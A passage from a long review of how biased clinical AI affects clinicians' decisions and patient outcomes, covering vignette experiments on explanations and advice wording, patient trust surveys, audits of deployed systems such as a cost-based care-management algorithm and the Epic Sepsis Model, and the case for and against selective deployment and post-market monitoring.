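The harm from a biased model was therefore greater than the benefit from a standard one. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. For example, an 80-year-old with heart failure might get antibiotics for pneumonia they don't have.

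Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes both no effect and a recovery of more than half the loss, so the trial doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

The result is still discouraging, because the researchers had made the faults easy to see. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The researchers had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction.

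A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not why. To use it, a clinician has to understand that colour indicates influence and not disease, recognise that bone density is no sign of pneumonia, and infer that the model is using age as a shortcut. A clinician who misses the first step may mistake the coloured area for a lesion and become more confident in the diagnosis. Even one who completes all three steps learns only that the prediction is unreliable, not what a sound model would have predicted, and has to fall back on unaided judgement, which was right 73% of the time. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and according to The Hospitalist, other kinds of clinician might have understood the explanations better.

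### Explanations in words

Language models can produce written explanations, which are easier to follow than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a medical journal's image quiz. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

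Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. With the list, they adopted the model's first choice in 80% of such cases. The step-by-step outputs were also right slightly more often than the bare diagnoses (80% of cases versus 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference (P = .016), but not when the researchers kept only the cases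 in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That restriction, however, left out many cases where the AI could have made a difference. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to be a good way to present correct diagnoses, but it hasn't been shown to make radiologists less likely to follow wrong ones.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians, but that biased responses removed much of the gain and additional reasoning from the model did not restore it.

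### Explanations that fit one group better than another

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Many methods explain a complex model M by fitting a simpler model E that imitates it, either for all patients or only for those similar to the patient in question. Fidelity is the share of patients for whom the two give the same prediction, and it can be calculated for each group g:

fidelity(g) = Pr(E(x) = M(x) | G = g).

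Suppose the two models agree for 95% of 900 patients in group A and for 75% of 100 patients in group B. Overall fidelity is 93%, but for a quarter of the patients in group B the explanation accounts for a prediction the model did not make.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) audited explanation methods and found that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. Attempts to narrow these gaps helped, but the improvement varied with the dataset and the method. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets and found that disparities between groups were more likely with some methods, including SHAP, a popular one that divides a prediction into contributions from each input.

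*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes part of the problem to sparse data. A simple imitation of the model fits badly where the model has few similar patients to learn from, or where its predictions change sharply between similar patients, and patients from minority groups are more often among these cases. The same explanation can also mean different things in two groups. The few earlier hospital visits behind a low risk score may reflect good health in one group and poor access to care in the other.

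The paper also argues that explanations fitted afterwards can never certify that a model is fair, because they use only its inputs and outputs, and an unfair procedure can produce the same outputs as a fair one. If so, a hospital can use these explanations to look for faults but not to rule them out.

Correcting a model can also change its explanations. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies this effect in clinical models. Clinicians who have learned to interpret one version's explanations may have to relearn how to interpret them after a correction.

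Research on fidelity compares explanations with models without involving clinicians, so it is unclear how much a fidelity gap affects care. If clinicians mostly disregard explanations, as they seem to have done with the heatmaps, the effect may be small. Results outside medicine are more hopeful. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who better understood visual explanations of biased models trusted those models less, which is how explanations should work. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found a benefit in parole decisions.

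### Advice as an instruction or a description

The wording of a model's output may matter more than any explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose between medical help and the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

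Some participants had no AI advice, and the rest saw advice from a language model, GPT-2. One version of the model was equally likely to suggest calling the police for every group, and the other suggested it much more often for Black or Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to produce this bias. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

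The results for clinicians are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of Black men.

| Advice | Black men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | Effect of AI advice to call the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
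| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without AI, clinicians showed no measurable bias. Biased instructions from the AI made them significantly more likely to call the police for Black men and for Muslim men. Non-experts responded in much the same way, so clinical expertise gave no clear protection. Biased descriptions had no significant effect for either group.

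The evidence that wording mattered is stronger for some of these results than others. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference in results between instruction and description could easily be due to chance for race (P of about .25) but probably isn't for religion (P of about .03). The drop in how closely clinicians followed biased advice, from 2.82 to 0.87, is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

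Descriptions also reduced the effect of the unbiased model's advice, from 2.74 to 1.57. A hospital that changes "start antibiotics" to "high risk of sepsis" might therefore protect patients from a biased model but lose part of the benefit of an unbiased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased descriptions because that model flagged implausibly many calls. Clinicians might not notice a subtler bias. The summaries also stated the men's race, which may have made participants more wary of their own prejudices.

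### A fair model that widened a gap

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) show that a model can increase inequality without being biased itself. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors in 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. Participants entered up to three diagnoses, saw an AI model's suggestion, and could then add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it. The main model was right for 47% of images, with similar accuracy on light and dark skin.

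On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. Both groups were less accurate on dark skin before they saw any suggestions. The suggestions widened this gap by five percentage points among primary care doctors but did not significantly widen it among dermatologists.

Patients with dark skin still benefited. The photographs were spread almost evenly over six skin types, two of which counted as dark. An average gain of nine points and a five-point difference between light and dark skin therefore imply gains of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. Withdrawing the model would shrink the gap but leave both groups worse off.

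Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted generalists to consider diseases they didn't know how to rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for instance, is typically red or pink on light skin but can be brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who doesn't know this may reject a correct suggestion. Among primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients, unaided accuracy was seven points lower on dark skin than on light. If Groh and colleagues are right, the remedy is to teach dermatology better, because the model is already equally accurate on light and dark skin.

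### Other ways to prevent over-reliance

Clinicians could record their own judgement before they see the model's output. The doctors in the skin experiment did this, and when the model's suggestion was wrong, they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. That is far better than the mammogram result, but recording a diagnosis first may not be the reason. No group saw the suggestion first for comparison, and the doctors learned the right answer after every image, so they could tell how often the model was wrong. Primary care doctors also made few correct diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could change. Their accuracy on the images with wrong suggestions fell by 1.2 percentage points. The drop was not statistically significant, but it would be nearly a tenth of their correct answers if they were right 13% of the time unaided.

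Small obstacles can also discourage clinicians from accepting advice too readily. When the button for adopting the suggestion as the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. Because the suggestions were often better than the doctors' own diagnoses, this lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care doctors.

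Another option is to show how uncertain a prediction is. This could help where a model has seen few patients from a group, if the uncertainty estimate is reliable for that group. It would probably not have helped in the respiratory failure trial, where the biased models gave high likelihoods to the wrong diagnoses, as models that use shortcuts can do. Clinical evidence is thin in at least some specialties. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes confidence displays and designs that force users to pause as available tools, but found no study that had measured automation bias with the newest general-purpose models in diabetes care.

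A system could also withhold its output in cases it is likely to get wrong and leave the decision to the clinician. For example, if an audit had revealed the pneumonia bias, the hospital could have hidden the pneumonia score for everyone aged 80 or over. Going by the trial's averages, clinicians would then be right 73% of the time instead of about 62%, though they would miss the three percentage points they might gain from a sound model. If most of the withheld cases come from one group, that group gets less help from AI than others do, and the clinicians treating it need enough time to work without that help. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

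There is little evidence so far that training in the use of AI helps. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent large errors, but the trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are hard to check.

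That is a reason to make outputs easier to check rather than to explain them, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends the same. For suspected heart failure, for example, the system might propose a BNP blood test, whose result doesn't depend on the model's reading of the X-ray.

Warnings about bias could lead people to reject correct advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 people used two disease-screening tools, one trained on balanced data and the other on unbalanced data. With the balanced tool, they could tell right advice from wrong better than chance. With the other, some noticed the systematic errors and began to reject correct advice. Among clinicians, this would be the dismissal bias that Rajkomar and colleagues describe.

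### Patients who distrust the model

Informed mistrust can widen the gap in the opening example. If one in ten patients in group 2 avoids the hospital because it uses AI, the share treated because of the model falls from 56% to about 50%.

Past discrimination in health care is linked to distrust of health systems' use of AI. For *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults and found that 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about a third lower odds of trusting the system to do so (odds ratio 0.66), and even lower odds of trusting it to protect them from harm by AI (0.57).

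Black respondents were no less trusting than white respondents in this analysis, and somewhat more likely to expect protection from harm. Because the analysis held discrimination and general trust in the health system constant, this suggests that Black and white patients with similar experiences view AI similarly. It does not show that the two groups trust AI equally overall.

Distrust of AI also extends beyond groups with a history of mistreatment. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* found in a randomised survey experiment that mentioning a doctor's use of AI reduced trust in the doctor and the intention to seek help, regardless of age, gender, education or political party. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 43.6% of patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, and that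 women trusted AI less than men did.

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing a remedy, in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. They asked US adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a specialist and an AI clinic. The main analysis covered 2,472 people, about three-quarters of them from racial or ethnic minorities. Black respondents chose AI less often than white respondents, with an odds ratio of 0.73. At that ratio, if 50% of white respondents had chosen AI, 42% of Black respondents would have done so.

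The researchers randomly varied what respondents read about the clinic. Some read that human doctors can be biased by racial stereotypes, and that careful design and testing had ensured that the AI's recommendations were unbiased. This assurance had no significant effect on their choices. Respondents chose AI more often if their doctor told them it was proven more accurate than specialists (odds ratio 1.48), if a counsellor at the clinic would spend 45 minutes listening to them (1.27), or if their doctor presented AI as the usual choice (1.25).

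The benefit of listening fits the team's earlier interviews, in which non-white patients in particular described medical staff ignoring or mistreating them. But these effects are averages over all respondents, so we can't tell from them what would reassure Black patients. Presenting AI as the usual choice also gives patients no information about whether they should trust it.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had 3,000 US adults choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. A clinician's presence made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, training data that represented the US population made them 12 points more likely, and certification by the local hospital made them 8 points more likely. Telling respondents that most of the training data came from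 white, male and wealthy people made them no less likely to choose a visit than telling them nothing about the data. They may have already assumed the data was unrepresentative, or they may not have seen why it mattered.

All of these remedies influenced hypothetical choices. The experiments did not test whether any of them makes real patients who have experienced discrimination more willing to go to a hospital or tell staff about their symptoms, so informed mistrust has no proven remedy.

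### From vignettes to wards

Vignettes can show that an output changes decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. Researchers make a large share of the outputs wrong so that they can measure an effect. In the respiratory failure trial, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model. Clinicians on a ward might meet such errors less often and be less prepared for them. They also see far more alerts, and according to the diabetes review, users override a system less often as alerts accumulate.

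Other differences from vignette studies could make practice safer. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses pneumonia on a ward can catch the mistake after seeing the patient again the next day, getting new test results or talking to colleagues, whereas a vignette ends with the diagnosis. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, but doctors who worked with the model usually caught them.

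*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial in real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that doctors did not simply copy its assessments. The comparison would probably not show whether doctors occasionally adopted a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot.

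Few of these experiments compare patient groups. The respiratory failure trial used models that were biased by age and weight, but its main results are averages over all the vignettes. The direct evidence that clinicians' use of AI can create or widen a gap between patient groups comes mainly from the hotline and skin disease experiments. Both took place online, and participants made their decisions from a short text or a single photograph.

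A vignette experiment also lasts only an hour or two, while trust in a model can grow or fade over months. Such an experiment therefore can't show whether nurses on a particular ward will eventually act on 90% of alerts about one group of patients and 70% of alerts about another.

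## Deployed systems: audits, corrections and withdrawals

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that a large US academic hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme, which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, Obermeyer said that this algorithm screened 70 million people a year by its maker's estimate, and that algorithms of the same kind screened 150 million.

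### Cost in place of illness

Outside researchers can usually examine only a commercial algorithm's output. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its training target and the patients' later records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and asked whether patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

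Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same cost of care in the following year. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, so the gap in health does not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

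The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers attribute to poorer access to care, distrust and discrimination. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. Race was not an input, so removing it could not have helped. Recalibrating the scores by group would not have helped either, because they already matched recorded costs in both groups.

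Patients with high scores received extra help, so the audit's results might have partly reflected the programme's effect on their health. The researchers tested for this and ruled out a large effect.

Later accounts of the study often quote its estimate that an unbiased algorithm would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' later health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions. The researchers also trained three real models on the same inputs, each with a different target, and the results were more modest.

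| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The group also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money. The new target is better if the purpose is to help the sickest patients.

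### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because they saw information from patients' records along with the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore made about a tenth of the possible correction, and even that may be due to chance (P = .83). Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as the patient's clinic and whether their insurance had been continuous.

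This study adds to the little evidence on how clinicians in live care respond to a model's output for different groups. As in New York primary care, clinicians seem to have passed on the inequality in the software's output largely unchanged. Neither study involved urgent alerts, such as those from a sepsis model, to which tired staff might respond differently.

### Whether the correction reached patients

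After the researchers contacted Optum, the algorithm's maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

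That figure comes from a test on stored records, so it measures how the new target would change the scores, not how many more Black patients enrolled or whether their health improved. At the time of the paper, releasing the improvement to customers was still a goal. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro, a product of its subsidiary Optum, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their letter.

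More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not name them, so it is unclear whether they include the one in the audit. He also said that many developers sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

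Obermeyer proposes that public insurers such as Medicare pay for an algorithm only if its developer discloses what it predicts and tests it on independent data, both overall and in each protected group. Vendors could keep their methods secret, because testers would need only the algorithm's predictions from them. Testers would also need a sound measure of illness, because checking this algorithm against costs in an independent dataset would have revealed nothing wrong. Obermeyer has an interest in the proposal, because he co-founded a company that offers free evaluations of this kind.

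### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a related weakness. Its developers defined sepsis by the treatment and care that patients received for it, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Clinicians give that treatment only when they suspect sepsis, so the model partly learned to predict when clinicians suspected sepsis.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the sepsis model against official diagnostic criteria, using 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

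The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before the pandemic with those in its first weeks. Fierce Healthcare reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Alerts per inpatient therefore more than doubled (1.43/0.65 = 2.2).

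A rise in alerts doesn't prove that a model has become less accurate. COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ damage, and hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were probably sicker. Some of the additional alerts may have identified people in danger, but already overstretched nurses had to respond to all of them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. He wants hospitals to have a governance body that can guide staff when alerts surge.

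One hospital switched the model off, which is presumably the discontinuation that Feng and colleagues mention. The published rise is a total for all patients, so it doesn't show whether false alarms increased more in some groups than in others, or which patients lost a useful warning when the alerts stopped.

In later tests, the first version's performance depended heavily on where it was used. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined data on 922,754 patients and calculated an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Almost all of the variation between sites (99.7%) reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

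The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares the model's performance at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that most needed its help. If one group of patients mostly goes to such hospitals, the model will perform worse for that group overall, and an audit within a single hospital can't detect the gap.

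### A new version and a new target

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes. The first version was a regression model with the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is a set of decision trees that Epic's customers train on local data. The target also changed to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis.

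The correction combined a better target with full retraining at each site. The new target is closer to the illness, but patients whose infections nobody suspected can still be missing from the training data.

The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. That is a clear improvement on 0.65, although the hospitals and methods differed. The positive predictive value was still low, so staff would face many false alarms.

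Local training may suit each hospital's patients better, but it complicates audits for bias. Each hospital now has its own model, so a finding of equal sensitivity across groups in Michigan is weak evidence about the version in Atlanta. Hospitals also can't easily pool their results to get enough cases from a small group, because they would be averaging over different models.

### Audits in Davis and Philadelphia

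Gupta, Sasaki, Crase and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed BE-FAIR, a procedure for auditing and redesigning predictive models. A team from several departments reviews earlier interventions, considers how racism may have shaped the data, and compares the model's performance across groups. The researchers applied BE-FAIR to a model the health system used to allocate population health services, using data on 114,311 people from September 2020 to October 2022.

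The model underestimated the risk of hospital admission for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients, relative to white patients. It also underestimated the risk for people in deprived areas. The reported differences range from 0.120 to 0.245 and appear to be in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses. If so, at a score where a white patient has a 10% risk, an African American patient has a risk of about 11.2% and a multiracial patient about 12.4%. Differences of this size matter mainly for patients close to the cut-off for extra help.

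The true gap could be smaller or larger than the measured one. If the model directed help mainly to white patients and this kept some of them out of hospital, their recorded admissions would drop, and the predictions for everyone else would look too low in comparison. But patients who have trouble getting care may stay at home when they need a hospital bed. Their recorded admissions would then understate their illness, and the measured gap would be too small.

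The study's main outcomes were the model's calibration and AUROC in each group. The results are evidence that the audit can find a bias, but they don't show that patients in the affected groups received more help afterwards.

The *P-WIN deployment* study, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, illustrates the opposite problem, in which an audit finds no significant bias. P-WIN predicts cardiac arrest, unplanned intubation and similar emergencies in intensive care. Between January and April 2026, the researchers ran it on live data from 1,005 patients without showing clinicians its alerts. Strictly speaking, this was a silent trial and not a deployment, so it can't reveal bias that arises from how staff respond to the alerts.

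The researchers called P-WIN fair although its sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients (P = .07). A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range of zero to about 50 percentage points for the gap. The researchers acknowledge the low statistical power as a limitation.

Only 29 white and 15 Black patients had emergencies that counted towards the test. Some had more than one, since the study's 99 emergencies occurred in 62 patients. A model that misses one emergency in a child is probably more likely to miss the next, so repeated events add less information than the same number of events in different children. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which treats every event as independent.

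Reliably detecting a gap this large takes about 45 cases in each group, according to the sample-size formula. At 15 Black patients every three months, the hospital would need nine months of data, which is quite feasible.

The emergencies P-WIN detected happened a median of 151 hours after admission, compared with 25 hours for those it missed. If Black children tended to deteriorate sooner after admission, this could explain part of the gap. The researchers could check this in their existing data.

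### Switching a model off

A hospital that finds a bias it can't correct has to decide whether to keep using the model. That decision should depend on how patients in each group would fare without the model, rather than on whether removing it would close the gap between groups.

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and clinicians without a model would find 60 in each group. With the model, they find 80 in group 1. In group 2, the model might mislead them so that they find only 50, or help a little so that they find 65.

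| Policy | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 if the model misleads | Found in group 2 if it helps a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model for everyone | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Model for group 1 only | 80 | 60 | 60 |

If the model misleads clinicians about group 2, switching it off for everyone helps that group but loses 20 cases in group 1. Using it only for group 1, which ethicists call selective deployment, avoids both harms. If the model helps group 2 a little, selective deployment harms that group by taking away the benefit, so the gap in the middle row alone does not justify withholding the model.

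A hospital could easily make the wrong decision about P-WIN by considering only its lower sensitivity for Black patients (0.57, compared with 0.83). The hospital's existing warning tool detected only 39% of all emergencies, and the staff's twice-daily safety huddles detected only 23%. Unless those methods work much better for Black children than for others, withholding P-WIN from Black children would leave more of their emergencies undetected. The study doesn't compare the existing methods by race, and the hospital would need that comparison before deciding.

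### For and against selective deployment

The argument for selective deployment is that patients should not lose a benefit just because others can't yet share it. Suppose a model helps doctors find more melanomas on light skin but misleads them about dark skin. Compared with using it only on light skin, waiting until it works for everyone would lose lives without saving any others. Temporarily excluding the patients whom the model would harm protects them, and developers can use the time to collect better data about them.

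One objection is that the exclusion may not be temporary. Once a product earns money from the patients it serves well, its developer has less reason to spend more on improving it for the others. The excluded group is also likely to be one that medicine has neglected before, since neglect is a common reason for groups to be underrepresented in training data. Patients who learn that the hospital uses its new system for other people may trust the hospital less, whatever the reason for excluding them.

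Withholding a model from patients by race also has practical difficulties. Race only roughly predicts where a model fails, so the rule excludes some patients who would benefit. Records often omit a patient's race. The rule also raises the same questions under Section 1557 as a race-specific threshold. These problems are smaller when the rule depends on something closer to the cause of the failure, such as the make of scanner or a missing blood test.

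Alternatively, mitigated deployment keeps the model on for everyone and adds safeguards for the patients on whom it performs poorly. In the example where the model misleads clinicians about group 2, a second clinician could review every patient in that group whom the first had cleared. If this review found half of the missed cases, the total found would rise from 50 to 75. That is 15 more than the 60 clinicians would find without the model, although some of the improvement comes from the extra review rather than the model.

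A safeguard that depends on staff noticing the model's mistakes is weak, because experiments with clinicians give little reason to rely on warning labels or explanations. A second review does not have this weakness, but it requires funding and staff. If a hospital can't provide the staff, it should not use the model for patients whom the model makes worse off.

Whichever policy a hospital chooses, it can keep running the model for patients whose clinicians do not see the output. The hospital then continues to collect evidence on how well the model works for them, without the feedback loop that alerts create. This need not take much computing power, since P-WIN processed 550 variables for about 100 patients every half hour on a single processor core. The hospital could also use the outcomes of excluded patients to judge whether a later version was good enough to end the exclusion.

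### How often hospitals check

In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, about three-quarters of US hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least a few of their models for bias, and only about 5% said they had checked none. But we can't tell from the answers what a check involved. A hospital would count as having checked its model whether it ran P-WIN's test or compared the costs of care in Obermeyer's example.

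Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. This claim is hard to reconcile with the checks reported in the survey unless many of those checks rely on the vendor's figures or cover only some of a hospital's tools.

There is less evidence on what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model once it was in use. This is too little evidence for Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch, because the sample is small and a hospital may have had arrangements that the researchers did not describe. Still, frontline staff are often the first to notice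 that alerts about one kind of patient are usually wrong, and these studies describe no formal way for them to change the model.

It can also be unclear whether the vendor, the hospital or the regulator is responsible for a deployed model. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and gives the cost algorithm and the Epic Sepsis Model as examples. Laws may apply, but nobody is clearly assigned to monitor a model, investigate its failures and tell the patients it has harmed.

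*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) recommends that hospitals assign each of these decisions to a named leadership role before they buy a model, and demand transparency from the vendor. It includes sample contract clauses and a simpler scheme for small and safety-net systems. Contracts are a sensible place to start, because a hospital that can't retrain a vendor's model needs a right to performance data and to a correction. A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to obtain that right.

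### Duties to monitor

In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act and the Medical Device Regulation together govern most clinical AI. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model is high-risk under the Act if it needs an independent assessment before sale and is a medical device or a safety component of one. Manufacturers must manage data quality, take measures against bias and monitor the product after it reaches the market.

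Neither law specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Rebocho and colleagues found no implementing rules specifically on fairness, and found that developers lack guidance on handling trade-offs. A manufacturer could therefore choose a measure on which its model does well, for instance by reporting calibration and leaving out a difference in missed cases between groups.

Their review covers 66 documents, of which 20 discuss continuous monitoring and 17 discuss audits. Many of these are proposals or official guidance, so the numbers don't measure how much monitoring hospitals do.

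In the United States, Section 1557 makes the organisations that use decision support tools responsible for looking for discrimination in them. Runquist wrote the four imperatives partly to help health systems continue this work as federal requirements narrow. A hospital can still audit its models when no rule requires it, but the audit then has to compete with the hospital's other priorities for funding.

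The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central means of tracking how they perform afterwards. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the agency has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to set up national surveillance of clinical AI. A group of hospitals will supply 12 months of post-deployment data, and ECRI will publish evaluations and interactive dashboards.

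Pooling data across hospitals could solve the problem of small numbers when every hospital uses the same model. If ten hospitals each had 15 Black patients with emergencies every three months, as in P-WIN, together they would reach the 45 needed within weeks. Pooling would work less well for models that each hospital trains separately. It would also require hospitals to record patients' groups and report missed cases for each group.

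If the programme includes only FDA-authorised devices, it may leave out tools like the cost algorithm, which rank patients for services but do not diagnose. The programme will keep recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so a full year of data from all of them is unlikely before 2028.
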